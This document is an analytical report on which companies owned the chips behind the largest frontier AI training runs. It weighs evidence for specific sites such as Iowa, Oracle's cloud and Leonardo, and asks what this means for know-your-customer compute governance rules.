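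The story also reports water use, but these figures alone can't link Microsoft's Iowa data centers to GPT-4's training. In July 2022, the month before OpenAI says it finished training, the data centers took in about 11.5 million gallons of water, or 6% of all the water used in the district. That figure covers every Microsoft data center there, and the company had been adding them for more than a decade. Microsoft also says it uses water for cooling only above 29.3°C, so high use in July partly reflects the weather. To connect the water use to GPT-4, an analyst would need at least the figures for a similarly hot month without the training run.

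No other public source clearly contradicts the claim that GPT-4 was trained in Iowa. OpenAI named Microsoft's Azure as the owner of GPT-4's hardware, which is consistent with that claim. SemiAnalysis placed GPT-3.5's training at a Microsoft campus in Iowa, on a cluster of about 25,000 A100s, and the same chips could have trained both models. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, which would have taken 25,000 A100s about 74 days at 40% utilization.

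The Associated Press story mentions a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors that Microsoft announced in 2020 without giving its location. The story leaves unclear whether this machine trained GPT-4, but the arithmetic also suggests that a newer and larger cluster is much more likely. If the 2020 machine used V100s, Nvidia's leading chip until May 2020, the training would have taken about 15 months. That is possible, but it would have occupied the machine for more than a year when OpenAI also had other models to train.

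"Likely" is therefore a fair label for GPT-4 if the label covers all of the training, but slightly too cautious if it covers only pre-training.

### Grok-2 on Oracle's cloud

In July 2024, The Information reported that xAI and Oracle had ended talks about a $10 billion expansion of their cloud deal. Elon Musk replied in a post, which Data Center Dynamics reproduced in full, that xAI had contracted for 24,000 H100s from Oracle "and Grok 2 trained on those".

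Other reports give different numbers. The same Data Center Dynamics article says xAI was renting around 16,000 GPUs from Oracle. Musk said in an earlier interview, according to Data Center Dynamics, that training Grok 2 takes about 20,000 H100s. Fortune (2024) put the number at around 15,000. These figures could all be roughly right if xAI had contracted for more chips than Oracle had delivered, or if it used only some of them for the run. They could also be careless estimates. By outside estimates, Grok-2 took about 3 × 10^25 operations, which 24,000 H100s could perform in 37 days and 15,000 in 59. Either number of chips would have been enough, so the disagreement matters for estimating xAI's capacity but not for deciding whether Oracle supplied it.

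xAI did have alternatives. Data Center Dynamics mentions that it also used Amazon's cloud and spare capacity in the data centers of X, Musk's social network. But its new cluster in Memphis opened too late for the main training. According to Wccftech, Musk announced that training there had begun on July 22, about two weeks after he had described Grok 2 as already in fine-tuning. Some of the last fine-tuning before the August release could have moved to Memphis, and no source rules that out.

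Two other sources indicate that xAI rented capacity from Oracle. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told investors in September 2023 that xAI had a contract to train its models on Oracle's cloud, according to Mobile World Live. Reuters' *Musk's xAI, Oracle end talks on $10 billion server deal* (2024) relays The Information's account, which cites several people involved in the talks and describes xAI as already renting Nvidia chips from Oracle. Neither source connects the chips to Grok-2. Only Musk does, and he was in a position to know and had little to gain from crediting a supplier he was leaving.

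There is therefore strong evidence that Oracle provided the computing capacity for Grok-2's training run, but the data center has not been identified. Pilz and colleagues matched the run to an entry called "Oracle OCI Supercluster H100s", which is named after a product Oracle sells and doesn't specify a building.

Tom's Hardware inferred where Grok 3 was trained before xAI confirmed it. When Musk announced that pre-training was complete, its article *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* placed the training on the Memphis cluster "based on timing". The inference was sound. Musk had said beforehand that Memphis would train Grok 3, and he put its pre-training at ten times the compute of Grok 2. That would have taken 100,000 H100s about 88 days, and more than five months had passed since July 22. xAI named the cluster when it released the model in February 2025. However, the Data Center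 Dynamics article that quotes Musk's plan to begin training "later this month" also says he expected the supercomputer to open by the fall of 2025. An analyst who relied on that opening date would have wrongly ruled out Memphis.

### Why ten articles can be worth one

Many outlets reported Musk's post about Oracle. Mobile World Live attributed the claim to him, while The Decoder (2024) wrote without attribution that xAI had leased 24,000 H100s from Oracle to train Grok 2. A search therefore returns articles that seem to agree, some with no sign that they share a source.

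This can be misleading. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that xAI trained Grok-2 on Oracle's chips, and thinks Musk would be four times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. After reading Musk's post saying so, the analyst should put the odds at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Now three articles repeat the post. If the analyst treats each as new evidence of the same strength, the odds become

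4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 to 1

or 99.6%. But the reporters would have written the same articles if Musk had been wrong. The articles are equally likely either way, so each should multiply the odds by 1, and the probability should stay at 80%.

Reporters do catch some errors. If each had a 10% chance of discovering and reporting that a false claim was false, then each article that let the claim stand would multiply the odds by 1 ÷ 0.9:

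4 × (1 ÷ 0.9)³ ≈ 5.5 to 1

That is about 85%. Ellison made his remark to investors ten months before Musk's post, so it can't have been copied from the post. Suppose the remark is weak evidence, only twice as likely if Oracle's chips trained Grok-2 as if they didn't. Adding it to the post alone gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, which is higher than the result of adding all three articles.

The probabilities are invented, but the order of the results doesn't depend much on them. In practice, analysts trace each article to its source before counting it. Bylines and shared details, such as the same round number or odd phrase, are useful signs of a common source. *Artificial intelligence technology behind ChatGPT was built in Iowa* (2023), in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, is the Associated Press story under another headline. Databases need the same check. Pilz and colleagues cite news coverage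 for both GPT-4 and Grok-2, so a claim that appears in an article and in the database probably comes from a single source.

### Mistral Large on Leonardo

Leonardo is a public supercomputer in Bologna. According to *LEONARDO* (2023), a technical paper about the machine, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a European Union body, owns it, and CINECA, a consortium of universities, hosts it. If the French developer Mistral trained its Mistral Large model there, it used neither a commercial cloud nor its own chips for the run.

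When Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, it thanked the operators of the Leonardo supercomputer for their resources and help, and also thanked CoreWeave. Three months later, it released a larger model, Mixtral, and thanked CoreWeave and Scaleway.

The suppliers' own pages are evidence against Leonardo. CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds* quotes Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix: "[Our models] were trained 100% on CoreWeave infrastructure." CoreWeave supplied the bracketed words, so readers can't tell which models Lacroix meant. He can't have meant all of them if Scaleway is right that Mistral used Scaleway's 1,016-chip cluster to build Mixtral. CoreWeave's page also discusses chips that came out long after Mistral Large, so the quotation may refer to later models. Both pages are advertisements, and each company has a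 reason to claim as much credit for Mistral's success as it can.

The size of the run is another reason to doubt that Mistral Large was trained on Leonardo. Mistral never published how much computation the model took, but its place among the 25 largest runs implies about 10^25 operations. At 40% utilization, that would have taken all 13,824 of Leonardo's A100 chips about 67 days.

Public supercomputing centers don't normally give one project the entire machine, because they award time to many projects. EuroHPC JU's *Velvet* describes an award of 4 million node hours on Leonardo over three months in 2025 for a family of language models. Leonardo's main partition has 3,456 nodes with four chips each, so this was more than half of its capacity for the period, if the unit on the page is correct. But the award would supply only about 7 × 10^24 operations. To train Mistral Large this way, Mistral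 would have needed a larger award within the ten months between the company's founding and the model's release in February 2024.

The estimate of 10^25 is rough, and if the true figure were a third of that, Leonardo would be a much more plausible site. Scaleway's cluster is even less likely to have been the only site, because the run would have taken more than nine months there. The provider was probably CoreWeave, because Mistral had been renting H100s from it since 2023, but CoreWeave doesn't say how many, and the site is unknown. The claim that Mistral "likely used Leonardo" is hard to defend for the main training run, although Mistral could have used the machine for experiments or part of the work.

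### Runs with no single location

All three cases assume that a run has one location. Pilz and colleagues make the same assumption in their database, where they define a cluster as chips on one continuous campus. But Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra, one of the 25 runs they checked, across several data centers. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distance between them are unknown. OpenAI said it also pre-trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centers. It released that model two days before Pilz and colleagues' cutoff, and the model isn't among their 25.

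Splitting a run between data centers is difficult because the chips have to exchange updates constantly. Signals take longer to arrive over long distances, and cables between sites carry much less data than the connections inside a building. Developers can lay more fiber, or they can let each site work on its own for longer before combining results, as in a method called DiLoCo. According to Transformer, researchers had used DiLoCo for a model with 10 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger. Transformer also reports that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has said Microsoft signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers, which he took as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI had learned to train across them. The deals are evidence that Microsoft wanted the connections, but they don't show which runs used them.

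The feasibility test can rule out a small site only as the sole location of a run. A site with 8,000 chips may be too small to have hosted a whole run and still have done a third of it. Once an analyst allows for several sites, the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Identifying the provider is more reliable than identifying the site. Google's report on the first Gemini models says that Google owned the chips, which is true of every site involved. Microsoft had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing until January 2025, so it very probably supplied or approved all of the capacity used for GPT-4.5.

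Different stages of training can happen in different places. According to Transformer, reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training because it requires fewer updates between chips. It can also run on clusters too small for pre-training. As reinforcement learning takes up more of the work, a model is more likely to have been trained in several places, and two accurate sources may appear to contradict each other. One example is the dispute over whether OpenAI did all of GPT-5.5's training at Abilene or only the reinforcement learning.

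Many data centers run other work alongside training. On the Leonardo supercomputer, one project's training run may share the machine with a climate model. Mistral uses CoreWeave software that lets customers run training and inference on the same cluster and move chips between them. So even proof that Mistral was the only tenant of a CoreWeave hall wouldn't show whether the chips there were used for training or inference in a given week.

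### Evidence since March 2025

Companies have made more specific statements about several newer runs than most of those behind the 25-run check. OpenAI named Abilene as the site for GPT-5.5, and Oracle named it for Astra-6. SpaceX told investors that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. If someone repeated the check for the leading models of late 2026, these runs would probably count as matches without a "presumably".

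Other recent disclosures don't give a location. Google described the pods behind Gemini 2.5 but not where they were. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a model page, says that Mistral trained Mistral Large 3 from scratch on 3,000 H200s. The page is unusually exact about the hardware but doesn't say who owned it. The feasibility test helps little, because many sites could house 3,000 H200s by the time Mistral released the model in December 2025. CoreWeave's page confirms that Mistral rented H200s there, so CoreWeave is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess.

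Each of the new site-level statements comes from a company that owns, rents out or has publicly associated itself with the site, and each concerns a campus that was already well known because of its size. Anthropic has made no comparable statement about any Claude model.

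## How much of the concentration claim is observed

A know-your-customer rule would apply to companies, so analysts can test the concentration claim if they know who owned the chips used in each run, even if they don't know which building it took place in. Of the 25 largest runs known in March 2025, a company involved has named the owner for seven, and analysts can infer the owner for 11 more. No outsider has independently documented the owner for any of the 25.

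### How proponents word the claim

Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that most AI companies would find it impractical to run their own data centers, and that compute providers are "in the majority of cases" cloud companies. But frontier developers aren't typical AI companies, because they are the most able to afford data centers. The second claim is about which companies usually supply compute, and it leaves out developers that supply their own.

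Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, write that anyone who wants to use AI chips must possess them or, "more commonly", rent them from a cloud provider. That claim covers every user of AI chips, from a student to Google. Their source for the dominance of a few cloud companies is a 2023 report by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, on the cloud market in general.

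The best-known version of the concentration claim is about frontier research. Heim and colleagues write that "the most advanced AI research is currently being conducted at or with these hyperscalers". They list nine: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Meta, Apple, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Research "at" a hyperscaler uses owned capacity, while research "with" one uses rented capacity, so the claim would be true whether all frontier developers rented their chips or none did. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some AI companies manage their own data centers.

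Later versions of the claim tend to emphasize renting. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google as examples of providers that would have to check their customers, and says that only approved users could then get the compute needed for frontier training. But a developer with enough chips of its own would have that compute without being approved. Epoch AI wrote in its newsletter that many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, "depend almost entirely on these hyperscalers", meaning Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle. This is a little too strong even for those two, since OpenAI also rents from CoreWeave and Anthropic from SpaceX.

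### Three claims and their evidence

The concentration claim combines three separate claims: a few companies own most AI chips, leading developers mostly use chips that other companies own, and frontier training runs in particular take place on such chips. The third matters most for a know-your-customer rule. Writers often support all three with the same few statistics.

| Statistic | What it compares | What it supports |
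|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers own 71% of AI compute | Chip owners with each other | A few companies own most AI chips |
| Companies own 80% of the capacity in a cluster database | Companies with governments and universities | None of the three claims |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68% of the cloud market in 2019 | Sellers of all kinds of cloud computing | A few companies dominate cloud computing in general |
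| Cloud partners own virtually all the compute OpenAI and Anthropic use | Use with ownership, for two developers | Some leading developers use other companies' chips |

Pilz and colleagues found that the private share of capacity in their database rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. They classified a cluster as private if a company owned it and as public if a government or university did, with a third category for mixed ownership or substantial government funding. The 80% figure therefore measures who owns the clusters, and it would be the same whether companies used all their chips themselves or rented them all out. Colossus 1, for example, was private when xAI trained Grok-3 on it and is still private now that Anthropic rents it.

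The 71% figure is good evidence that ownership is concentrated, but the total includes chips that Google and Meta use themselves, so it doesn't show how much capacity is available to rent. The newsletter gave about two-thirds, probably because Epoch AI published it before correcting its double count of Oracle's chips.

Epoch AI states that cloud partners own virtually all of the compute OpenAI and Anthropic use. These totals combine research, training and inference, so they don't directly show where either company trained its models. They are still strong evidence that both used rented capacity for their largest training runs, because a developer with almost no chips of its own must have used someone else's. The evidence would be much weaker for a developer that rented 60% of its compute, since it could have done all its training on the 40% it owned.

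A search of Epoch AI's older cluster database for clusters whose owner and user differ would miss some rented capacity, because the database lists OpenAI and Microsoft as both joint owners and joint users of planned clusters in Wisconsin and Atlanta. The entries for Abilene's later phases list the owner and user separately, but they quote an early report that Oracle would lease the cluster to Microsoft, which would then rent it to OpenAI.

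### Public cloud regions as a proxy

Some researchers study where cloud companies offer chips for rent, because the companies publish that information. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to list the companies' cloud regions in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of connected data centers in one area. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 offered at least one of the Nvidia GPUs they looked for, and nine offered H100s.

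They give two reasons for studying public clouds. The first is that many kinds of developers, including academics, can use them. The second, for which they cite Sastry and colleagues, is that much frontier training takes place within Google, Microsoft and Amazon or through their partnerships with AI companies. Their list of partners includes Google DeepMind, which is part of Google, so the partnerships also include both rented and owned capacity.

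The seven runs whose chip owner is on record show how poorly this proxy works for frontier training. The census excludes TPUs, which Google used to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It also excludes clusters that companies keep for themselves, such as those used to train Grok-3 and three Llama models. Oracle, which supplied the chips for Grok-2, isn't one of the six companies it covers. That leaves GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on a cluster Microsoft built exclusively for it. If Microsoft offered A100s to other customers in the same region, the census could record those, but they would be different chips.

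The number of regions is also a poor measure of capacity. China had 27 regions with GPUs and the United States had 22, yet Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute. Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't count chips. They interviewed ten experts, including three at large cloud companies, but none would or could give them numbers. The type of chip was more informative, since eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States. Their census is useful for its main purpose, finding out which countries could apply their laws to rented GPUs, but it isn't evidence that frontier developers use those GPUs.

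### The 25 largest runs by provider

Pilz and colleagues tried to match each of the 25 runs to a cluster. The table classifies the same runs by chip owner instead.

| Capacity | Evidence | Runs | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | Stated | GPT-4, Grok-2 | 2 |
| Rented | Inferred | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large, Mistral Large 2 | 8 |
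| Owned | Stated | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Grok-3, Llama 3-70B, Llama 3.1-70B, Llama 3.1-405B | 5 |
| Owned | Inferred | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-72B, Doubao-pro | 3 |
| Not established | None | GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus, Aramco Metabrain AI, Nemotron-4 340B, Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Reka Core | 7 |

The inferences vary in strength. Microsoft had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing when OpenAI trained GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Anthropic rented virtually all its compute, mainly from Amazon and Google, so its three models were almost certainly trained on rented chips, though it isn't clear whose. Mistral had publicly credited only outside suppliers of computing. Google owned essentially all TPUs at the time. Alibaba runs its own cloud, and the 2025 transparency index recorded a self-owned cluster for Alibaba's flagship model.

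Doubao-pro is the weakest case. Its developer, ByteDance, had bought an estimated 310,000 Nvidia Hopper chips by the end of 2024, but it could also have rented chips.

Pilz and colleagues don't name a provider in their notes for six of the last seven runs. For the other, Nemotron-4 340B, they suggest a cluster called "NVIDIA CoreWeave Eos-DFW", but the name doesn't show which of the two companies owned the chips. The developers' own papers may well settle some of these cases.

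The unclassified runs put limits on the answer. If *r* runs are known to be rented, *u* are unknown and there are *n* in all, then:

*r* ÷ *n* ≤ rented share ≤ (*r* + *u*) ÷ *n*

The lower bound assumes that every unknown run used owned capacity, and the upper bound that every one used rented capacity. Counting only stated evidence, two runs are rented and 18 are unknown:

2 ÷ 25 = 8%, and (2 + 18) ÷ 25 = 80%

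Companies' statements alone therefore leave the question almost completely open. Accepting the inferences gives ten rented runs and seven unknown:

10 ÷ 25 = 40%, and (10 + 7) ÷ 25 = 68%

For a majority, at least 13 runs must have used rented capacity, including three or more of the seven unknown runs. Inflection and Reka, two startups that probably rented, account for exactly three of the unknown runs. If only those three were rented, the rented share would be 52%. A majority is therefore plausible, but it would be narrow and depend on two minor developers.

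The evidence better supports the wording of Heim and colleagues. Eight of the rented runs used chips from companies on their list of hyperscalers, and another seven runs used a listed company's own chips. Research "at or with" hyperscalers therefore accounts for 15 to 22 of the runs (60% to 88%), a majority even at the lower bound. But seven of those 15 runs had no outside customer.

The word "few" is also fairly accurate for these runs. Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google supplied eight of the ten rented runs, and the other two, both for Mistral models, probably used smaller or public suppliers.

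The bounds don't allow for classification mistakes, which would come in groups because four developers made all ten rented models. If Anthropic had secretly owned a large cluster in 2024, which is very unlikely, three models would change category at once. The count of 25 therefore contains fewer than 25 independent pieces of evidence.

### The leading developers of late 2026

There is no comparable list of the largest training runs of late 2026, so it is more practical to look at developers than at individual runs. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers the five developers that Epoch AI believes have the most compute.

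| Developer | Main chip owner | Evidence about recent training | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | OpenAI and Oracle have named Abilene | Stated |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google and others | It rents most of its compute, but no one has placed a run | Inferred |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google trained Gemini 2.5 on its own TPUs | Inferred |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | It uses its parent company's chips | Inferred |
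| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | SpaceX told investors it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 | Stated |

On stated evidence alone, one of the five rents, one owns and three are unknown, so the rented share is between 20% and 80%. With the inferences, it is two out of five, or 40%. The range narrows to a single figure only because the inferences classify all three unknowns.

Epoch AI says that leading Chinese developers can also count as frontier developers, and that it started with American ones because it knows them better. If Alibaba were added as an owner and DeepSeek as unknown, renters would still be a minority, at two or three of the seven developers (29% to 43%).

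Some of these inferences are weaker than they would have been two years earlier. Epoch AI writes that developers inside larger companies "presumably mostly" use their parents' compute, but notes that Meta has signed deals to rent from cloud companies. Google now rents from SpaceX. According to ABI Research's *Hyperscalers Tap Neoclouds to Run Internal AI Workloads*, Microsoft agreed to pay $17.4 billion for capacity from Nebius, which specializes in renting out AI chips. The capacity is for Microsoft's internal AI team to develop models, and most of it will come from a 300-megawatt site in New Jersey. Microsoft may therefore train its own models on rented chips, even though it is one of the largest owners of AI chips.

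Besides buying TPUs, Anthropic has signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease data centers in the United States, according to a report by The Information relayed in Colorado Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. If Anthropic installs its own TPUs in a leased building, the models it trains on them will use owned capacity.

The list of providers has also changed, so a rule that named them in 2024 would have needed an update within two years. SpaceX wasn't among the nine hyperscalers in 2024, but by November 2026 it was making more than half its money by renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026). The reason may be partly technical. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus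 1 to its other data centers because of delays and mismatched chips. Meta, which had no cloud business, was reportedly discussing a $10 billion leasing deal with Anthropic in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026).

It can also be unclear which company is the provider. ABI Research describes an arrangement in which OpenAI rents from Google and CoreWeave supplies the infrastructure behind Google's platform. CoreWeave owns the chips, but its customer is Google. If only CoreWeave had to identify its customers, it could comply without naming OpenAI.

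### How the result depends on definitions

The table shows how much the answer moves when the definition changes. All but the first row use both stated and inferred evidence.

| Counting rule | 25 runs | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Rented, stated evidence only | 8–80% | 20–80% |
| Rented | 40–68% | 40% |
| Rented, with dedicated leases counted as owned | 24–52% | 0–20% |
| At or with a hyperscaler, rented or owned | 60–88% | 80% |

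If dedicated leases count as owned capacity, GPT-4 is no longer in the rented group among the 25 runs, because Microsoft built the cluster exclusively for OpenAI. The table is based on the assumption that the same was true of OpenAI's three later models, which is likely but undocumented. Among the five developers, OpenAI counts as an owner because of its lease at Abilene. Anthropic would too if it trains mainly at New Carlisle or Colossus 1, which would leave no renters.

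Whether a dedicated lease should count as owned or rented capacity depends on the question. OpenAI controls the work at Abilene much as an owner would, so an economist comparing the developers' resources might reasonably group OpenAI with Google. For a know-your-customer rule, the lease should count as rented capacity because Oracle still owns the chips, meters their use and could cut off access.

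Weighting runs by compute can reverse the result. The list of 25 is itself a ranking by estimated compute, but five of the runs are enough for an example: about 3 × 10^26 operations for Grok-3, 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1-405B, 3 × 10^25 for Grok-2, 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 10^25 for Mistral Large. Three of the five used rented capacity, or 60%. But in units of 10^25 operations, their share of the compute is:

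(3 + 2 + 1) ÷ (30 + 3.8 + 3 + 2 + 1) ≈ 15%

Grok-3 accounts for nearly all of the difference. Even if the other 24 runs had each been as large as Llama 3.1-405B, Grok-3 alone would have used about a quarter of the total compute. The weighted result therefore depends heavily on the compute figure for Grok-3, which comes from Elon Musk's remark that its pre-training took ten times the compute of Grok-2.

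Weighting has the opposite effect for the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used 2.93 million of the five developers' 6.13 million H100-equivalents, or 48%, compared with 40% when each developer counts equally. Taking the ends of the 90% intervals that make this share smallest would give 30%, and taking those that make it largest would give 64%. These figures include inference, so they are only a rough guide to training.

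A single contract can move the weighted rented share past half. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI was using Colossus 1, which holds roughly 275,000 H100-equivalents. Transferring that capacity to Anthropic, with everything else unchanged, raises the share from 48% to 52%. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle had 470,000 H100-equivalents at that time, with Anthropic as the sole or main user. Counting that dedicated lease as owned would instead lower the share from 48% to 40%.

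### Silent owners and silent renters

Missing evidence could bias the count in either direction. A company that trains on its own chips has no supplier to announce a deal and may have no reason to mention the hardware. Epoch AI's cluster database, for example, missed nearly all of Google's TPUs. If such a company trains a large model for internal use, the run may never appear on a list of known runs. Companies that rent out capacity like to advertise their customers, so a count based on public reports would make renting look more common than it is.

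Uneven disclosure makes owning look more common than it is. Some owners are eager to publicize their clusters. Meta published an engineering post about its two large ones, and xAI promoted Colossus as the biggest in the world. But OpenAI declined to name o3's compute provider, and Anthropic hasn't named one for any particular model. Amazon, Anthropic's main supplier, had no confirmed clusters in the database's analysis.

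Among the 25 runs, the second bias appears to be stronger. Companies have named the chip owner for five of the eight runs that probably used owned capacity, but for only two of the ten that probably used rented capacity. A count based only on company statements would therefore include more than twice as many owned runs as rented ones, although rented runs were probably slightly more common.

That comparison can't detect runs missing from the list. Adding five unrecorded in-house runs would bring the total to 30 and lower the rented share to between 33% and 57%. Adding five unrecorded rented runs instead would raise it to between 50% and 73%. Unrecorded in-house runs seem more likely, because a renter's supplier knows it has a large customer and often has to report the revenue.

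### What the premise has to show

Supporters of provider-based oversight can reply that it doesn't require most frontier training to be rented. Heim and colleagues chose the term "compute provider" over "cloud" partly to include companies like Meta that mainly supply themselves. They also define a provider as a legal entity, not a data center, so a regulator would need to know that Google supplied the compute for a Gemini model, but not which data centers it used.

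In a related argument, Heim and Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several locations. A government could follow the owners' chip purchases and rely on rental companies' records for everyone else. It could also have rental companies share information so that a customer couldn't hide a large training run by splitting it among them. This approach depends on ownership being concentrated, which is the best-supported of the three claims. The rented share would affect only how much monitoring relied on each method.

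The objection is that an owner has no customer to identify, so it would be reporting on itself. Enforcement is also harder when a developer owns its chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it. Oracle could therefore stop OpenAI from training at Abilene, but at Google's data centers that power belongs to Google, the company a regulator might want to stop.

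In-house training also weakens Heim and colleagues' argument that overseeing compute providers reduces the regulatory burden because each one typically serves several AI companies. When a developer supplies its own compute, overseeing the provider doesn't reduce the number of companies to oversee, so the regulator might as well regulate the developer directly.

Inspections could restore some independence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that regulators examine providers' customer records, usage logs and system settings. Regulators could examine the same logs at a company that trains its own models. However, the government would need the staff and legal powers to do this checking itself. Inspections may be a good policy, but the case for them doesn't depend on rented capacity being concentrated.

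The importance of the rented share also depends on whom the rule is supposed to find. An article in Lawfare describes the purpose of the US proposals as showing who is training the most powerful AI systems. Yet the draft rule of January 2024 covered only foreign customers, so it would have revealed nothing about OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Identifying them isn't difficult anyway. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that customer checks on training usually involve large, identifiable customers with long-running jobs, and Oracle hardly needs a law to learn who is using Abilene. (The same paper reports an objection that powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete. That concerns the use of finished models more than frontier training.)

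If the rule is meant to find unfamiliar developers, how today's leaders get their chips is only indirect evidence. It matters more whether a newcomer could assemble enough chips without renting them. Mistral apparently couldn't, but DeepSeek reported training V3 on a cluster of only 2,048 chips, which by most accounts it owned. xAI rented at first, then built its own cluster. A rule that covered American cloud customers would have applied to Grok-2 but not to Grok-3, which xAI released six months later and trained with about ten times as much compute.
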